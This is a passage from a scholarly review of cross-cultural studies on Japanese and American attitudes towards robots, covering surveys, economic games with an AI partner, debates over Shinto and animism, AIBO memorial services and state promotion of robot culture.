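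Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, asked Japanese students and American adults whether robots can feel fear, pain and joy. On a scale from 1 to 10, the Japanese averaged 3.45 and the Americans 2.17. Both averages are well below the middle of the scale. The Japanese respondents leaned towards denying that robots have souls or feelings, but less firmly than the Americans did.

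Findings on artefacts in general conflict. Ikari and colleagues asked Americans and Japanese people whether they feel that a handmade object holds part of its maker's soul, whether they name the things around them, and whether they feel pity when they throw out something they have used for years. They also asked how far cars, fish, mountains and the ocean have intentions, feelings or free will. The two groups scored almost exactly the same. But the Japanese adults who answered the questions about chatbots scored higher on animism than the Americans, and the Chinese scored highest.

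The conflict may arise partly because Ikari and colleagues left out the Japanese animism scale's items about divinity in nature, which they considered too closely tied to Shinto. This made the questionnaire fairer to Americans but removed the questions on which Japan was most likely to stand out. Their result therefore counts against the idea that Japanese people are more inclined to personify their belongings, but it leaves open whether they more often sense something divine in nature.

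### Thinking it wrong to harm a robot

Ikari and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan in the first large comparison of moral attitudes towards robots in the two countries. Respondents looked at pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated thirteen short scenes from "completely acceptable" to "completely unacceptable". In some scenes a person attacks a robot, for example by shooting at it with a pellet gun or beating it with a spatula because it failed at its job. In others a person leaves a robot out in the rain or tells it that it is too ugly to stand at an entrance. The researchers adapted the scenes from a standard set about human victims by replacing the victims with robots, and called the resulting score "moral care for robots".

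Japanese respondents found these acts less acceptable than Americans did, by an average of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65 per cent of the time.

Ikari and colleagues then examined which people within each country objected most. They measured anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the most important and most advanced beings, and combined their questions about animism and about human traits in non-human things into one animism score. In the regressions below, a coefficient of 0.19 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on a trait score, on average, 0.19 standard deviations higher on moral care than people who match them on the other traits in the model.

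| Trait | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Empathic concern for other people | 0.32 | 0.25 |

In Japan, more animistic people objected more to the mistreatment of robots, as the popular account predicts, while in the United States they objected slightly less. But the two countries had the same average animism score, so Japan's greater moral care cannot come from more animism, at least as Ikari and colleagues measured it. A defender of the popular account could still say that animism works differently in Japan, perhaps because people there already think of robots as the kind of thing that can have a soul, but that is a new hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

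Ikari and colleagues name anthropocentrism as the main driver of the gap between the countries. Americans scored higher on it, and anthropocentric Americans cared less about robots, but the survey shows only a correlation. Empathic concern also complicates the explanation, because it was the best predictor of moral care for robots in both countries, and Americans scored much higher on it than the Japanese. That should have made Americans the more protective group.

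Religion had little influence. In the United States, people who believed more strongly in gods, spirits and an afterlife cared slightly less about robots, while in Japan they cared slightly more. How often people visited a temple, shrine or church made no significant difference in either country.

People can also call an act unacceptable without thinking that it wrongs the robot. They may object to leaving a robot in the rain because it is wasteful, or to mocking its drawings because it is bad manners. Ikari and colleagues did not ask about the same acts against human beings, so their Japanese respondents may have been stricter about waste and rudeness in general. The researchers consider this kind of problem unlikely because they adjusted for empathic concern. That adjustment only partly addresses the problem, since a person can detest bad manners without feeling much sympathy for anyone.

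### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares people's willingness to exploit an AI with their willingness to exploit another person, which is its main strength. The team recruited 600 people in Japan through an online labour market in the summer of 2021 and compared their choices with those of 604 people in an earlier American experiment. Each person played one round of a game for real money, against either another person or an AI. Earlier findings conflicted. Some surveys suggested that the Japanese see machines as similar to humans, while a review of fifty studies suggested that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than Westerners do. The team therefore predicted that players in both countries would exploit the AI, though possibly less in Japan.

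In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate by letting the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for the second player alone. A second player who takes the 100 points exploits someone who has already cooperated, so fear of a bad partner cannot explain the choice. In Japan the extra 30 points were worth ¥60, or about half a US dollar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The researchers set the AI to cooperate as often as human players had in the same role.

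| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The clearest result was among the second players, 56 per cent of whom repaid the AI's cooperation in Japan, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. Greater generosity overall does not explain the difference, because the Japanese players repaid other humans slightly less often than the Americans did.

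The Prisoner's Dilemma gave weaker evidence of a difference between the countries. Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans, while the Japanese treated both alike. But among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the difference between the countries in that gap was not statistically significant. The difference may still be real, since it appeared clearly in another game, but the result needs repeating.

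Karpus and colleagues write in their abstract that the exploitation of machines is "absent in Japan", but their data do not show that. Japanese second players repaid the AI ten percentage points less often than they repaid humans, and by the team's own calculation the experiment had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in Japan. The data do support the weaker claim that Japanese players exploited the AI less than American players did.

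After the game, players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human, averaging 1.5, whereas Japanese players felt about as guilty in either case. Japanese players who had exploited an AI still rated their happiness at 5.1 on average.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt may have restrained the Japanese players, but they present this as speculation and mention other possibilities. Japanese players may worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine. They may also be more likely to imagine a person who gains or loses from the AI's score, although the AI's points benefited nobody. If they felt guilty because they imagined such a person, their guilt was towards a human being and is not evidence about the moral status of machines.

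The researchers state that "culture" in their paper means only the country where a person lives, and that language or economic and political circumstances might have produced the difference.

LMU, the Munich university where Karpus works, was less careful in its press release, *Philosophy* (2025), where it announced that Americans and Europeans exploit robots significantly more often than the Japanese do. The experiment had no European players. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier research that found people in the United Kingdom exploiting machines, but they did not compare those players with the Japanese ones. LMU also left out the uncertain result of the Prisoner's Dilemma and wrote of "robots", although the players never saw a robot and knew their opponent only from a few sentences about an AI. A reader of the release would conclude that a scientific journal supports the old contrast between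 a West that exploits robots and a Japan that respects them.

### Blame and rights

Karpus and colleagues cite work by Komatsu's team as a hint that Japanese people may be readier to see robots as moral patients, meaning beings to whom people owe something. But Komatsu's team studied whether people blame robots, and something can deserve blame without being a moral patient. A company, for example, can deserve blame for an oil spill although it cannot suffer. The ability to suffer doesn't make something blameworthy either, since a newborn baby can suffer but nobody would blame it for anything.

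In their experiments, a repairman or a repair robot in a mine can save four miners from a runaway train by doing something that will kill a fifth. Some participants refused to judge the robot, saying for instance that it was only a machine or that its programmers were responsible. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the Japanese participants refused, compared with an average of 32 per cent in earlier American studies. In a second experiment, run in both countries, the gap narrowed to 19 per cent in Japan against 25 per cent in the United States. In both countries, participants who did judge the robot blamed it more for failing to act than they blamed the man. The Japanese participants' stronger belief that robots can feel did not explain their greater willingness to judge them, which is another reason to treat the two measures separately.

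Neither Ikari's team nor Karpus's asked whether robots should have rights. Evidence that Japanese people object more to cruelty towards robots does not show that they want robots to have legal protection. Someone who would never shoot at a robot may see nothing wrong with its owner selling it, wiping its memory or scrapping it, but a right would protect the robot against at least some of these acts, even when they suited the owner.

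### Why the difference between countries does not identify its cause

Japanese respondents attribute more mind to robots than Americans do, and they are less willing to mistreat or exploit machines. Both differences are solid enough to need an explanation, although the second rests mainly on one survey and one experiment. Studies have not found a general Japanese fondness for robots.

Yam and colleagues propose explanations from history, religion and exposure to robots, and acknowledge that most of these mechanisms remain untested. In their historical account, early societies in both East and West believed the world was full of spirits, but over the last 3,000 years Western thinkers came to treat humans as exceptional. In their religious account, Buddhism and Shinto kept humans and spirits in one natural world, where machines can also belong. Jews and Christians learned to put humans above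 other things, so a clever machine looks like an outsider and a rival. In their exposure account, people in Asia meet more real robots, and Japanese children grew up with helpful fictional ones such as Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon, while Americans watched *The Terminator*.

An obvious objection to the first two accounts is that few people today hold the old beliefs. Yam and colleagues reply that the effects of history can persist after the beliefs fade, and they cite research in China, where people from rice-growing and wheat-growing regions still differ in how they think. That research is persuasive partly because the regions share a government and a written language. Japan and the United States share neither. Both accounts predict a gap between the two countries, but many other differences between them could also explain one.

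Exposure is easier to measure, but so far it explains little. Researchers disagree about which country has more of it. MacDorman's Japanese respondents had more experience of robots than the Americans. Haring's Japanese respondents had more experience of robots through the media than the Europeans, but less in person. Castelo and Sarvary found that Americans came across robots in the news media more often, and Ikari and colleagues found no difference. The effects of exposure also vary. In a 2006 study by Nomura's team, Japanese students who had seen real robots had less negative attitudes than those who had not. In Ikari's survey, people with more experience of robots objected slightly less to their mistreatment, in both countries. Yam and colleagues suggest that the quality of people's encounters with robots may matter more than the number.

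Part of the gap may come from translation. The English version of Ikari's questionnaire uses "mind", while the Japanese version uses the broader word *kokoro*. The difference in Karpus's instructions could matter more. American players read that the AI was being developed to be "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions". The Japanese text uses *ki ni suru*, which in everyday speech means to mind or worry about something, and explicitly states that the AI is aware of the bonuses at stake. Players who have read that an AI minds how things turn out have more reason to feel guilty about cheating it.

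Japanese and American respondents may also use rating scales differently. In Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, the Japanese comfort scores range from 5.19 to 7.42 and the American scores from 3.34 to 8.35. Japanese respondents gave a lower score even to the picture of a human being. If they avoid the ends of a scale, every picture will seem to affect them less. The same habit would raise their score for robot souls, because the American average was close to zero.

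A habit of choosing the middle of rating scales cannot explain all the differences between Japanese and American responses. Komatsu's Japanese students gave robots 7.28 out of 10 for abilities such as memory and self-control, which is further from the middle than the American score of 5.96. Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese players who had cooperated successfully reported extreme feelings as readily as Americans did. The Trust game also had no middle option, so the players' decisions in it are better evidence of a real difference than any of the ratings.

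The samples also differ between countries. In Komatsu's second experiment, the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers who averaged 37. Women made up 80 per cent of the Japanese group in Castelo and Sarvary's third experiment but only 43 per cent of the American one. In Karpus's study, less than a third of the Japanese players were women. The gender imbalance matters because women in Ikari's survey objected more than men to the mistreatment of robots. Researchers can adjust for age and gender, and several of these teams did, but not easily for whatever leads people in each country to sign up for online research. Castelo and Sarvary ran their first experiment in English in both countries, so their Japanese sample included only people who could fill in an English questionnaire.

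Even with better samples and translations, researchers could not identify the cause of a difference by comparing only Japan and the United States, because the two countries differ in religion, language, schooling, law and much else. Comparisons within a country can narrow the possibilities. Among students of East Asian descent at a Canadian university, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot slightly more than those born there (d = 0.25). The two groups may also differ in wealth or command of English, so this is only weak evidence that growing up in Canada made the difference. If it did, the attitude can weaken within a generation, which would count against the idea of a fixed cultural character.

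## Whether Shinto and animism explain the difference

One explanation attributes the Japanese attitude to robots to an old religious view of nature. For this to be true, Japan must have had a tradition of seeing soul in things, the tradition must have lasted long enough to influence people alive today, and it must be the reason they respond to robots as they do. Surveys cannot settle the history, and the evidence on present-day motives tends to count against the explanation. In the large survey by Ikari and colleagues, people who often visited shrines or temples objected to the mistreatment of robots no more than people who rarely visited them.

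### How old Shinto is

In a 1981 article, the historian Toshio Kuroda rejected the popular account of Shinto as an unbroken native religion. Most Western specialists have since taken his article as their starting point. As Teeuwen and Scheid (2002) summarise in *Tracing Shinto in the History of Kami Worship*, Kuroda argued that until at least the Kamakura period (1185–1333), writers used "Shinto" more or less as a synonym for the kami, not as the name of a religion.

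Kuroda then looked at worship in the later Heian and Kamakura periods, when kami worship belonged to *kenmitsu* Buddhism, the system of exoteric and esoteric schools that dominated religious life. Worshippers honoured kami and buddhas side by side in large complexes that were both temple and shrine. Kuroda denied that this was a mixture of two religions, because he found no separate Shinto that could have mixed with Buddhism.

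Groups that specialised in kami worship began to describe their teachings as Shinto towards the end of the medieval period, at first within a Buddhist framework. In the Edo period (1603–1868), Confucian scholars hostile to Buddhism took up the new tradition, but ordinary people's kami worship stayed within Buddhism. According to a study by Hiromi Maeda, which Teeuwen and Scheid introduce, most village shrines in the Kantō region lacked even a *torii*, the gate that now marks a shrine, and Buddhist monks or the villagers themselves ran them. A non-Buddhist Shinto gained general acceptance only after 1868, when the Meiji government forced shrines and temples to separate.

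Kuroda denied that kami and shrines had formed an independent religion, but he did not claim that they were recent inventions. Historians still disagree about when to begin the history of Shinto. Teeuwen and Scheid prefer the fourteenth century, when the idea of a "Way of the kami" took shape, but they accept that a broader definition could include the imperial court's national system of offerings, which officials codified in 927. Antoni (2011), in *Does Shinto History 'Begin at Kuroda'?*, emphasises the continuities of political Shinto. An earlier date would give P2 little support, however. The idea that all things have souls is theological, and Allan Grapard, who studied the court's system, found detailed instructions for rituals but no overarching theology.

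A defender of P2 can give up the word "Shinto" and appeal to kami worship, which is old. But Teeuwen and Scheid stress that kami cults were local and diverse, and that every attempt to unify them failed. When villagers tie a sacred rope around one rock and leave the rocks beside it bare, this is evidence that they think that rock is special, but hardly evidence that they see spirit in everything.

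It is also hard to say how many Japanese people Shinto influences now. Breen and Teeuwen write in *A new history of Shinto* that official statistics count more than a hundred million adherents, well over 80 per cent of the population, yet only a small percentage of people call themselves Shintoists in questionnaires. Most people take part in some shrine custom, such as a visit at New Year, without attaching much meaning to the word "Shinto". If Shinto affects how they treat robots, it probably does so through such customs rather than through a creed.

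### The spiritual intellectuals

The picture of Shinto as a gentle religion of nature owes much to a group of writers whom the scholar of religion Susumu Shimazono named the "spiritual intellectuals" in 1993. Gygi describes them as a mix of folklorists, anthropologists, scholars of religion and other public figures, active from the 1970s to the 1990s. They connected Japanese identity with a supposed original religion centered on animism. Many progressive thinkers had avoided Shinto because of its role in wartime emperor worship, but a religion of trees and rivers that was older than the state did not carry that association.

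The German scholar Inken Prohl wrote a book about five of these writers. *Inken Prohl*, Pye's (2002) review of the book, lists them as Takeshi Umehara, Shin'ichi Nakazawa, Tetsuo Yamaori, Tōji Kamata and Yasuo Yuasa. With variations, all five proposed that Japanese religion is integrative, mysterious and generally superior to Western religion, which they said divides the world in two and destroys the environment.

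The philosopher Umehara explains how he reached this view in *Ancient Postmodernism* (2009). After Japan's defeat in 1945 he read Nietzsche and Heidegger, but he could not live by a philosophy of emptiness and turned to his own country's religious past. For many years, memories of state Shinto had given him "an allergic reaction" to the subject. He came to believe that Shinto began as nature worship among the Jōmon people, who lived by fishing and gathering for thousands of years before rice farming arrived about 2,300 years ago. He also predicts that Western modernity will collapse and that the principles of the next age will come mainly from non-Western cultures, "especially Japanese civilization".

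Umehara calls his reconstruction of the original Shinto world view "conjecture". He bases part of it on old words such as *nakigara*, a word for a corpse. It resembles the word for a snake's cast-off skin, which suggests to him that the early Japanese thought of a dead body as an empty shell. The Jōmon people left no texts that could confirm this. The oldest Japanese book, the *Kojiki*, dates from 712, more than a century after Buddhism arrived.

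Umehara also uses Japanese Buddhism as evidence of an older native belief. Around the tenth century, an influential school in Japan taught that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees can become buddhas. Indian Buddhism had taught that only human beings can, so Umehara infers that the native belief had changed the imported religion. But he has no independent record of that belief, and if he formed his picture of it partly from later Buddhism, the two were bound to look alike.

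He concedes that people everywhere probably believed in an eternal cycle of life and death during the Stone Age, and that the Japanese differ only in having kept this belief better than others. This matters for P2 because his argument then depends on the belief having survived all the changes since, which conjecture about its original form cannot show.

Prohl considered it "highly improbable" that the ancient Japanese had a belief system one could usefully call animistic, since religion changed often and varied by region. The oldest evidence also doesn't suggest a peaceful relationship with spirits. Gygi cites Edwina Palmer's analysis of the earliest local records, in which people had to pacify violent gods before they could live alongside them. Kuroda's *The World of Spirit Pacification* (1996) describes how the religious establishment of medieval Japan managed the cults of vengeful spirits.

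The search for an uncorrupted early Japan began long before Umehara. *A deep genealogy of Japanese green nationalism from the long 19th century* (Hudson, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Norinaga Moto'ori, an eighteenth-century physician who spent thirty years studying the *Kojiki*. He concluded that Japan had been a harmonious community until contact with China introduced Confucianism and Buddhism. He did not particularly emphasise the natural environment. That emphasis came with the geographer Shigetaka Shiga, whose 1894 bestseller made landscape a source of national pride. Shiga was influenced by Samuel Barnett, an English clergyman who had toured Japan and thought that no other nation loved the beauties of nature as much.

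Later writers moved the ideal past further back, from the world of the *Kojiki* to the Jōmon period, which most Japanese people did not regard as part of their culture until the second half of the twentieth century. The Jōmon people may nonetheless have been animists. But writers have changed the date and content of the supposed tradition several times while keeping the conclusion that the original Japan was harmonious and foreigners spoiled it. This suggests that they were more attached to the conclusion than to any particular evidence for it.

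### Harmony with nature

Okuno's version of P2 assumes that East Asian villagers once lived on friendly terms with animals and plants. Kureha objects that there may have been no such friendship to transfer to machines. He traces the idea partly to an American, Lynn White, who in the 1960s blamed the ecological crisis on the Judaeo-Christian teaching that humans should rule over nature. In 1974 Masao Watanabe contrasted this teaching with a Japanese view of humans as part of nature. Kureha calls such arguments "eco-nationalism", a term he takes from Morioka. Morioka replies to them that European and American environmental thinkers have advocated harmony with nature for two hundred years, so there is no reason to call the idea Japanese.

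The forests are a good test, because Umehara thinks the Japanese should be prouder of them than of anything else. Forest covers two-thirds of the country, which he attributes to farming arriving late and to rice growers using the plains and leaving the hills mostly untouched. The historians Kureha cites give a different account. Conrad Totman found that heavy logging brought Japan's forests to a crisis twice before industrialisation, in ancient times and in the early modern period. The forests survived the early modern crisis because the shogunate and the villages restricted felling and planted trees. Totman argues that they did so for practical reasons, not out of love for nature.

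Katsutaka Hōjō adds that much of the countryside was treeless from the late sixteenth century until modern times. He thinks people forgot this after the Second World War, when large cedar plantations and the depopulation of villages covered the hills with trees again. If so, part of what Umehara admires as the inheritance of a forest civilisation dates only from his own lifetime.

Attitudes to nature today do not fit the contrast between East and West any better. Kureha cites a 2015 survey in which Oyamada and colleagues compared how people of different nationalities imagine nature. Chinese respondents were relatively inclined to see it as a resource, and Koreans as a partner to live with. Japanese and American respondents both tended to see it as scenery.

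Other writers point to Japan's memorial services for whales as proof of kindness towards animals. Ikuo Nakamura, a scholar of religion, argues that the services arose from awe and fear. A whaler who prays for the whale he has killed may fear what its spirit will do to him. The *tsukumogami* tales, in which tools take revenge, are a similar reason to be cautious about inferring kindness, because someone who applied that tradition to a discarded robot would try to appease it.

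The environmental history undermines the claim that believing in spirits made people friendly to the things that had them, and Okuno's explanation of friendliness towards robots depends on that claim. But the history does not refute P2 completely. Logging shows what people did to trees, and a woodcutter may believe that a tree has a spirit, apologise to it and cut it down anyway. The evidence of fear even supports the idea that people took the spirits of animals and tools seriously. Revenge usually implies a grievance, so the *tsukumogami* tales may reflect the idea that someone can wrong a tool.

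### A belief about belief

Gygi calls techno-animism "a belief about belief" because it expresses what observers think the Japanese think. He adapts this point from Darryl Wilkinson, who made it about recent scholarship on animism in general. His main example is Jennifer Robertson, whose articles of 2007, 2010 and 2014 use almost the same passage to attribute the popularity of robots to Shinto. She writes that vital forces called kami are present everywhere in the universe, including in dolls, cars and robots.

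Gygi considers the articles excellent in other respects, but objects that the passage assumes an unbroken belief for which there is little evidence. He also argues that Robertson's picture of Shinto as a peaceful religion in which all beings are equal comes from the spiritual intellectuals, not ancient sources. A foreign anthropologist and a Japanese engineer who both say that machines have life in Shinto may therefore have got the idea from the same popular writers.

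People can be right about what others believe, so Gygi also needs evidence that the Japanese do not take living objects for granted. He offers a story about the priest Eikan, who in 1082 was walking around an altar in worship when the statue of the buddha Amida climbed down and joined him. Eikan stopped in astonishment, and Amida looked back and told him that he was slow. Gygi argues that the event counted as a miracle because nobody expected statues to move. The story is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a person who believes that a statue houses a spirit could still be amazed to see it walk.

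Jensen and Blok, in *Techno-animism in Japan* (2013), defend the concept of techno-animism without claiming to know what Japanese people believe. They use cases of it for theoretical experiments in the style of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who wanted anthropologists to describe humans and non-humans in the same terms. They hope to find an alternative to the Western tendency to divide the world into active subjects and passive objects, and to find it in a modern, technically advanced country. In a passage Gygi quotes, they say Shinto interests them as "a vehicle for rethinking relations with the non-human world".

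They avoid the word "belief" because it can make anthropologists sound superior, as if they had knowledge and natives had only beliefs. Instead they speak of a "Shinto cosmogram", borrowing a term from the historian of science John Tresch. A cosmogram is a physical object that a society uses as a shared model of the universe, whereas a cosmology exists only in people's heads.

Gygi agrees with them about the dangers of "belief" and of treating Japanese culture as fixed, but he replies that they cleaned up Shinto by leaving out its militarist past, and that their examples do not fit the Shinto label. The memorial services that Japanese primatologists hold for laboratory monkeys follow a Buddhist pattern, and the robot priest was Buddhist too. He also thinks their interpretation brings back the belief they tried to avoid, since they still present the examples as signs of a distinctively Japanese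 way of understanding things.

How much Gygi's corrections damage Jensen and Blok's argument depends on how they use Japan. If Japan is a thought experiment, the examples need not be accurate, since even an invented society could teach a reader to question the division between subjects and objects. Yoneyama, for example, argues that the animism in Hayao Miyazaki's films can challenge basic assumptions of modernity and the social sciences, and films can do that whatever their audience believes. But if Jensen and Blok want Japan to show that a real modern society lives by a different arrangement, they need accurate examples, and Gygi's corrections weaken their argument.

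### How objects come to seem alive

Gygi accepts that objects in Japan can appear alive, but he attributes this to what people do to them, which he calls a technology of animation. His clearest example is the work of Buddhist sculptors and priests. After an "eye-opening" ceremony, worshippers treat a statue as a real presence of the Buddha. When monasteries made a statue of a famous abbot, they mixed his ashes into the lacquer, often placed his bones inside, and gave the statue crystal eyes so that worshippers could exchange looks with it. This effort would be unnecessary if everyone already thought wood was alive.

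He arranges the ways things come to seem alive along two scales. One runs from absorption, which he calls cathexis, to opacity. A calligrapher's brush is at the absorption end because, in a practised hand, it seems to become part of the body and share the calligrapher's life. Hidden buddhas, statues that temples rarely or never display, are at the opacity end. They seem powerful because worshippers cannot see or handle them.

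The other scale runs from docility to recalcitrance. Gygi's example of docility is the Geminoid, a remote-controlled android that Hiroshi Ishiguro built in his own likeness. After about five minutes, operators identified with it so strongly that they reacted when someone poked its cheek, although they could not feel the touch. A recalcitrant object seems alive because it resists. At a gathering of owners, the anthropologist Akinori Kubo watched an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, walk up to a paper screen, look around and push its head through the paper. The owner ran to free the robot and blamed its mischievous personality, though an engineer would probably have blamed a sensor that failed to recognise the screen. Kubo thinks the incident would have looked like an ordinary malfunction if the owner had not reacted so quickly.

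This account has two advantages over P2. It explains why people animate particular objects at particular moments and ignore most of the things around them. It also applies to people outside Japan, such as the Western driver who suspects a broken-down car of malice, an example Gygi takes from the anthropologist Alfred Gell.

It also allows for people who like robots because they have no soul. At a dance performance in London in 2017, Gygi's Japanese friend Jun preferred the small robots, which kept falling over, to the human dancers. Jun found them cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and so no selfishness. At another event, a disabled visitor wept with joy because an android, ASUNA, kept looking at them. People's glances had often hurt this visitor, who knew the android was not judging anyone. Techno-animism would instead predict that people warm to a robot because they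 sense a spirit in it.

Gygi's evidence consists mostly of anecdotes, though, and his theory explains a difference between countries only with his further claim that Japan has an unusually long history of techniques for bringing objects to life. A defender of P2 could welcome this claim, because it makes religious history relevant again. They could argue that rites have taught people in Japan how to treat some objects as alive, without a doctrine that all objects are. Kureha cites a 2020 survey by Takahashi that would fit this argument. Japanese students were more likely than American students to agree that a soul *can* come to dwell in a thing, as one would expect of people who have seen ceremonies meant to put one there.

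### The memorials for AIBO

Journalists and scholars often cite the temple funerals for AIBO robot dogs as proof of techno-animism. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) gives a detailed account based on fieldwork. In April 2018 White attended a service at a rural temple, where the priest, Bungen Ōi, stood before 109 robot dogs on a three-tiered altar. About fifty people watched. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits, then moved along the rows with his prayer beads to release the spirits from their mechanical bodies. A small humanoid robot, Palro, recited the closing sutra.

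The service also had a practical purpose. Sony discontinued AIBO in 2006 and stopped repairing the robots. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, set up A-FUN to repair them, and the company needed parts from robots that could not be repaired. Norimatsu asked Ōi to hold a ceremony that would help owners part with their robots. A-FUN's employees outnumbered the owners at the service, and afterwards they packed the robots into boxes and took them away as "organ donors". Norimatsu and Ōi firmly deny that money is the motive.

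A supporter of P2 can cite plenty of evidence here. Japanese people have held memorial rites for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, and also for dolls. Ōi's prayer for the robots says that "there is no difference between inanimate and animate objects". It adds that a sensibility particular to the Japanese can save civilisation from disaster, much as Umehara had argued. On this reading, people are simply applying an ancient view of objects to robots.

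The details make this reading less convincing. Ōi wrote the prayer himself in 2015 instead of using the customary fixed verses, and in it he discusses the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Nobel's dynamite and the difference between scalars and vectors. He also told White and Katsuno that his teachers had taught him the doctrine that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees have buddha-nature, but he had not understood it. He finally grasped it through AIBO, "not through thinking but through feeling". The priest's account reverses the order in P2, where religious belief makes people receptive to robots.

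Gygi's account fits better, because people had worked hard to make AIBO seem alive. Its engineers wanted it to have *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", and thought surprise and charm were essential to this. They rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that AIBO would love its owners but sometimes say "nasty things" to them, making it recalcitrant by design. They also gave it four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood. Owners added death as a fifth, and the temple provided a ritual for it.

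White and Katsuno share Gygi's objections to talk of a uniform Japanese animism, but they think scholars who treat the living robot as a puzzle to solve can miss the pleasure people take in it. They call this attitude amusement, a playful willingness to treat AIBO as both artificial and alive. Ōi's prayer ends by addressing "the spirit seemingly within the machine", in a Japanese phrase that leaves open whether there is one. Matsunaga, a consultant and early buyer of companion robots, said he believed his possessions had spirits "because I want to think so".

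Both men seem to be speaking playfully rather than reporting a fact, and this may affect how one should read the surveys. A respondent in the same mood might give a robot a few points out of ten for having a soul without holding a settled belief about it. But White and Katsuno concentrate on Ōi, and they acknowledge the danger of generalizing from one irreverent monk. His attitude may not be typical even of the people at his services.

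Similar ceremonies take place without any Shinto or Buddhist background. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations for why people consider robots animate* (2021) describes soldiers who grew attached to the PackBot, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. They insisted on having their own robot repaired when they could have had a newer model, and held funerals with a gun salute for robots that were beyond repair. The article still attributes Japanese attachment to robots partly to Shinto. But both groups became attached through experience with a machine, the soldiers by working with one in danger and the AIBO owners by living with one that engineers had designed to be lovable. The soldiers then used a ceremony they already knew from military life, while a Buddhist temple provided one for the AIBO owners. Religious history explains why the owners' ceremony included a sutra.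 To show that it also explains their attachment, a defender of P2 would need evidence that Japanese owners grow fonder of the same robot than owners elsewhere do.

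## How the state, industry and laboratories built a national robot culture

Several scholars of Japanese robotics argue that ministries, companies and engineers promoted the common claim that an old religious view of nature explains how people in Japan respond to robots. In their account, officials and firms wanted the public to buy robots and accept them outside factories, so they presented robots as a continuation of Japanese tradition, though most of that continuity is recent. Because robots then looked like a natural part of Japanese life, these scholars argue, people were less likely to debate the choices that came with them, such as who should look after the old.

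### Acceptance and a market

The Japan scholar Cosima Wagner writes in *„Tele-Altenpflege“ und „Robotertherapie“* (2016) that Japanese governments have backed the idea that robots could help old people in their own homes since the 1980s. After 2000, officials, engineers and manufacturers published many papers suggesting that robots would save the country's ageing society. In a 2009 talk, *“Robophily” as National Character?*, Wagner noted that government strategy papers listed "next generation robots" among the seven most important industries for Japan's economic future.

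More than 22 million people visited the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, the centre of the Japanese car industry, where about a hundred robots cleaned, gave directions, provided security and looked after children. In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Selma Šabanović (2014) connects the Expo with the economy ministry's plan to turn "partner robots" for the general public into a growth industry. An industry association and a government agency wrote safety guidelines for the Expo because they feared that a mishap might "hinder a healthy penetration of robots into human lives".

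The government's 2006 science and technology plan, which Šabanović cites, is the most direct evidence of motive. The government expected projects that linked culture and art with new technology to make the public more accepting of it. Officials also used Astro Boy's image widely to gain support for robotics, according to research by the historian Kenji Ito, which Šabanović also cites.

This effort suggests that officials did not think being Japanese was enough to make people accept robots. But it is only weak evidence that the public was reluctant, because a ministry may campaign for something popular to make it more so, just as car makers advertise heavily to people who already love cars.

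### Tradition on display

The Expo's organisers placed *karakuri ningyō*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period, at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion as forerunners of the modern machines. The Japan Pavilion stood inside a woven bamboo structure and displayed only one robot, PARO, a therapy robot shaped like a baby harp seal that visitors could stroke at the door. Photographs inside contrasted the country's rural past with its urban present. Šabanović observes that the Expo presented technology as in harmony with Japanese values, without explicitly mentioning the social and ecological upheaval that technology had brought to the country.

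Companies and museums also linked robots to Japanese tradition. Mitsubishi named its household robot Wakamaru after a famous twelfth-century general and gave it a shape resembling a samurai in formal dress. In 2007 the National Museum of Nature and Science in Tokyo held an exhibition that led from the mechanical dolls through animated films to the latest robots.

Kovacic (2018), in *The making of national robot history in Japan*, describes such displays as part of a wider effort by companies and government to give robots a "lineage" and the nation a robot history. Kovacic links this history to *nihonjinron*, the literature on Japanese uniqueness, and to *monozukuri*, which literally means "making things" but suggests an artisan's pride and skill when applied to Japanese manufacturing. Tracing robots back to the work of artisans makes them seem less like new commercial products.

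### A seal, a dancer and a violinist

Šabanović studied how this happens inside laboratories. In spring 2005 she began a four-month stay at AIST, a national research institute in Tsukuba, mostly in the laboratory that develops PARO. She also visited sixteen other laboratories and interviewed twenty-five researchers. She did not ask them about culture, but the roboticists started most of the conversations about it. However, they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, and they were speaking English to a foreigner, so they may have emphasised what was Japanese about their work. Šabanović acknowledges this but says she found the same concerns in their publications and in years of later contact. That contact included a joint project with PARO's designer, Takanori Shibata, which gave her unusual access but also made her a colleague of one of the people she was writing about.

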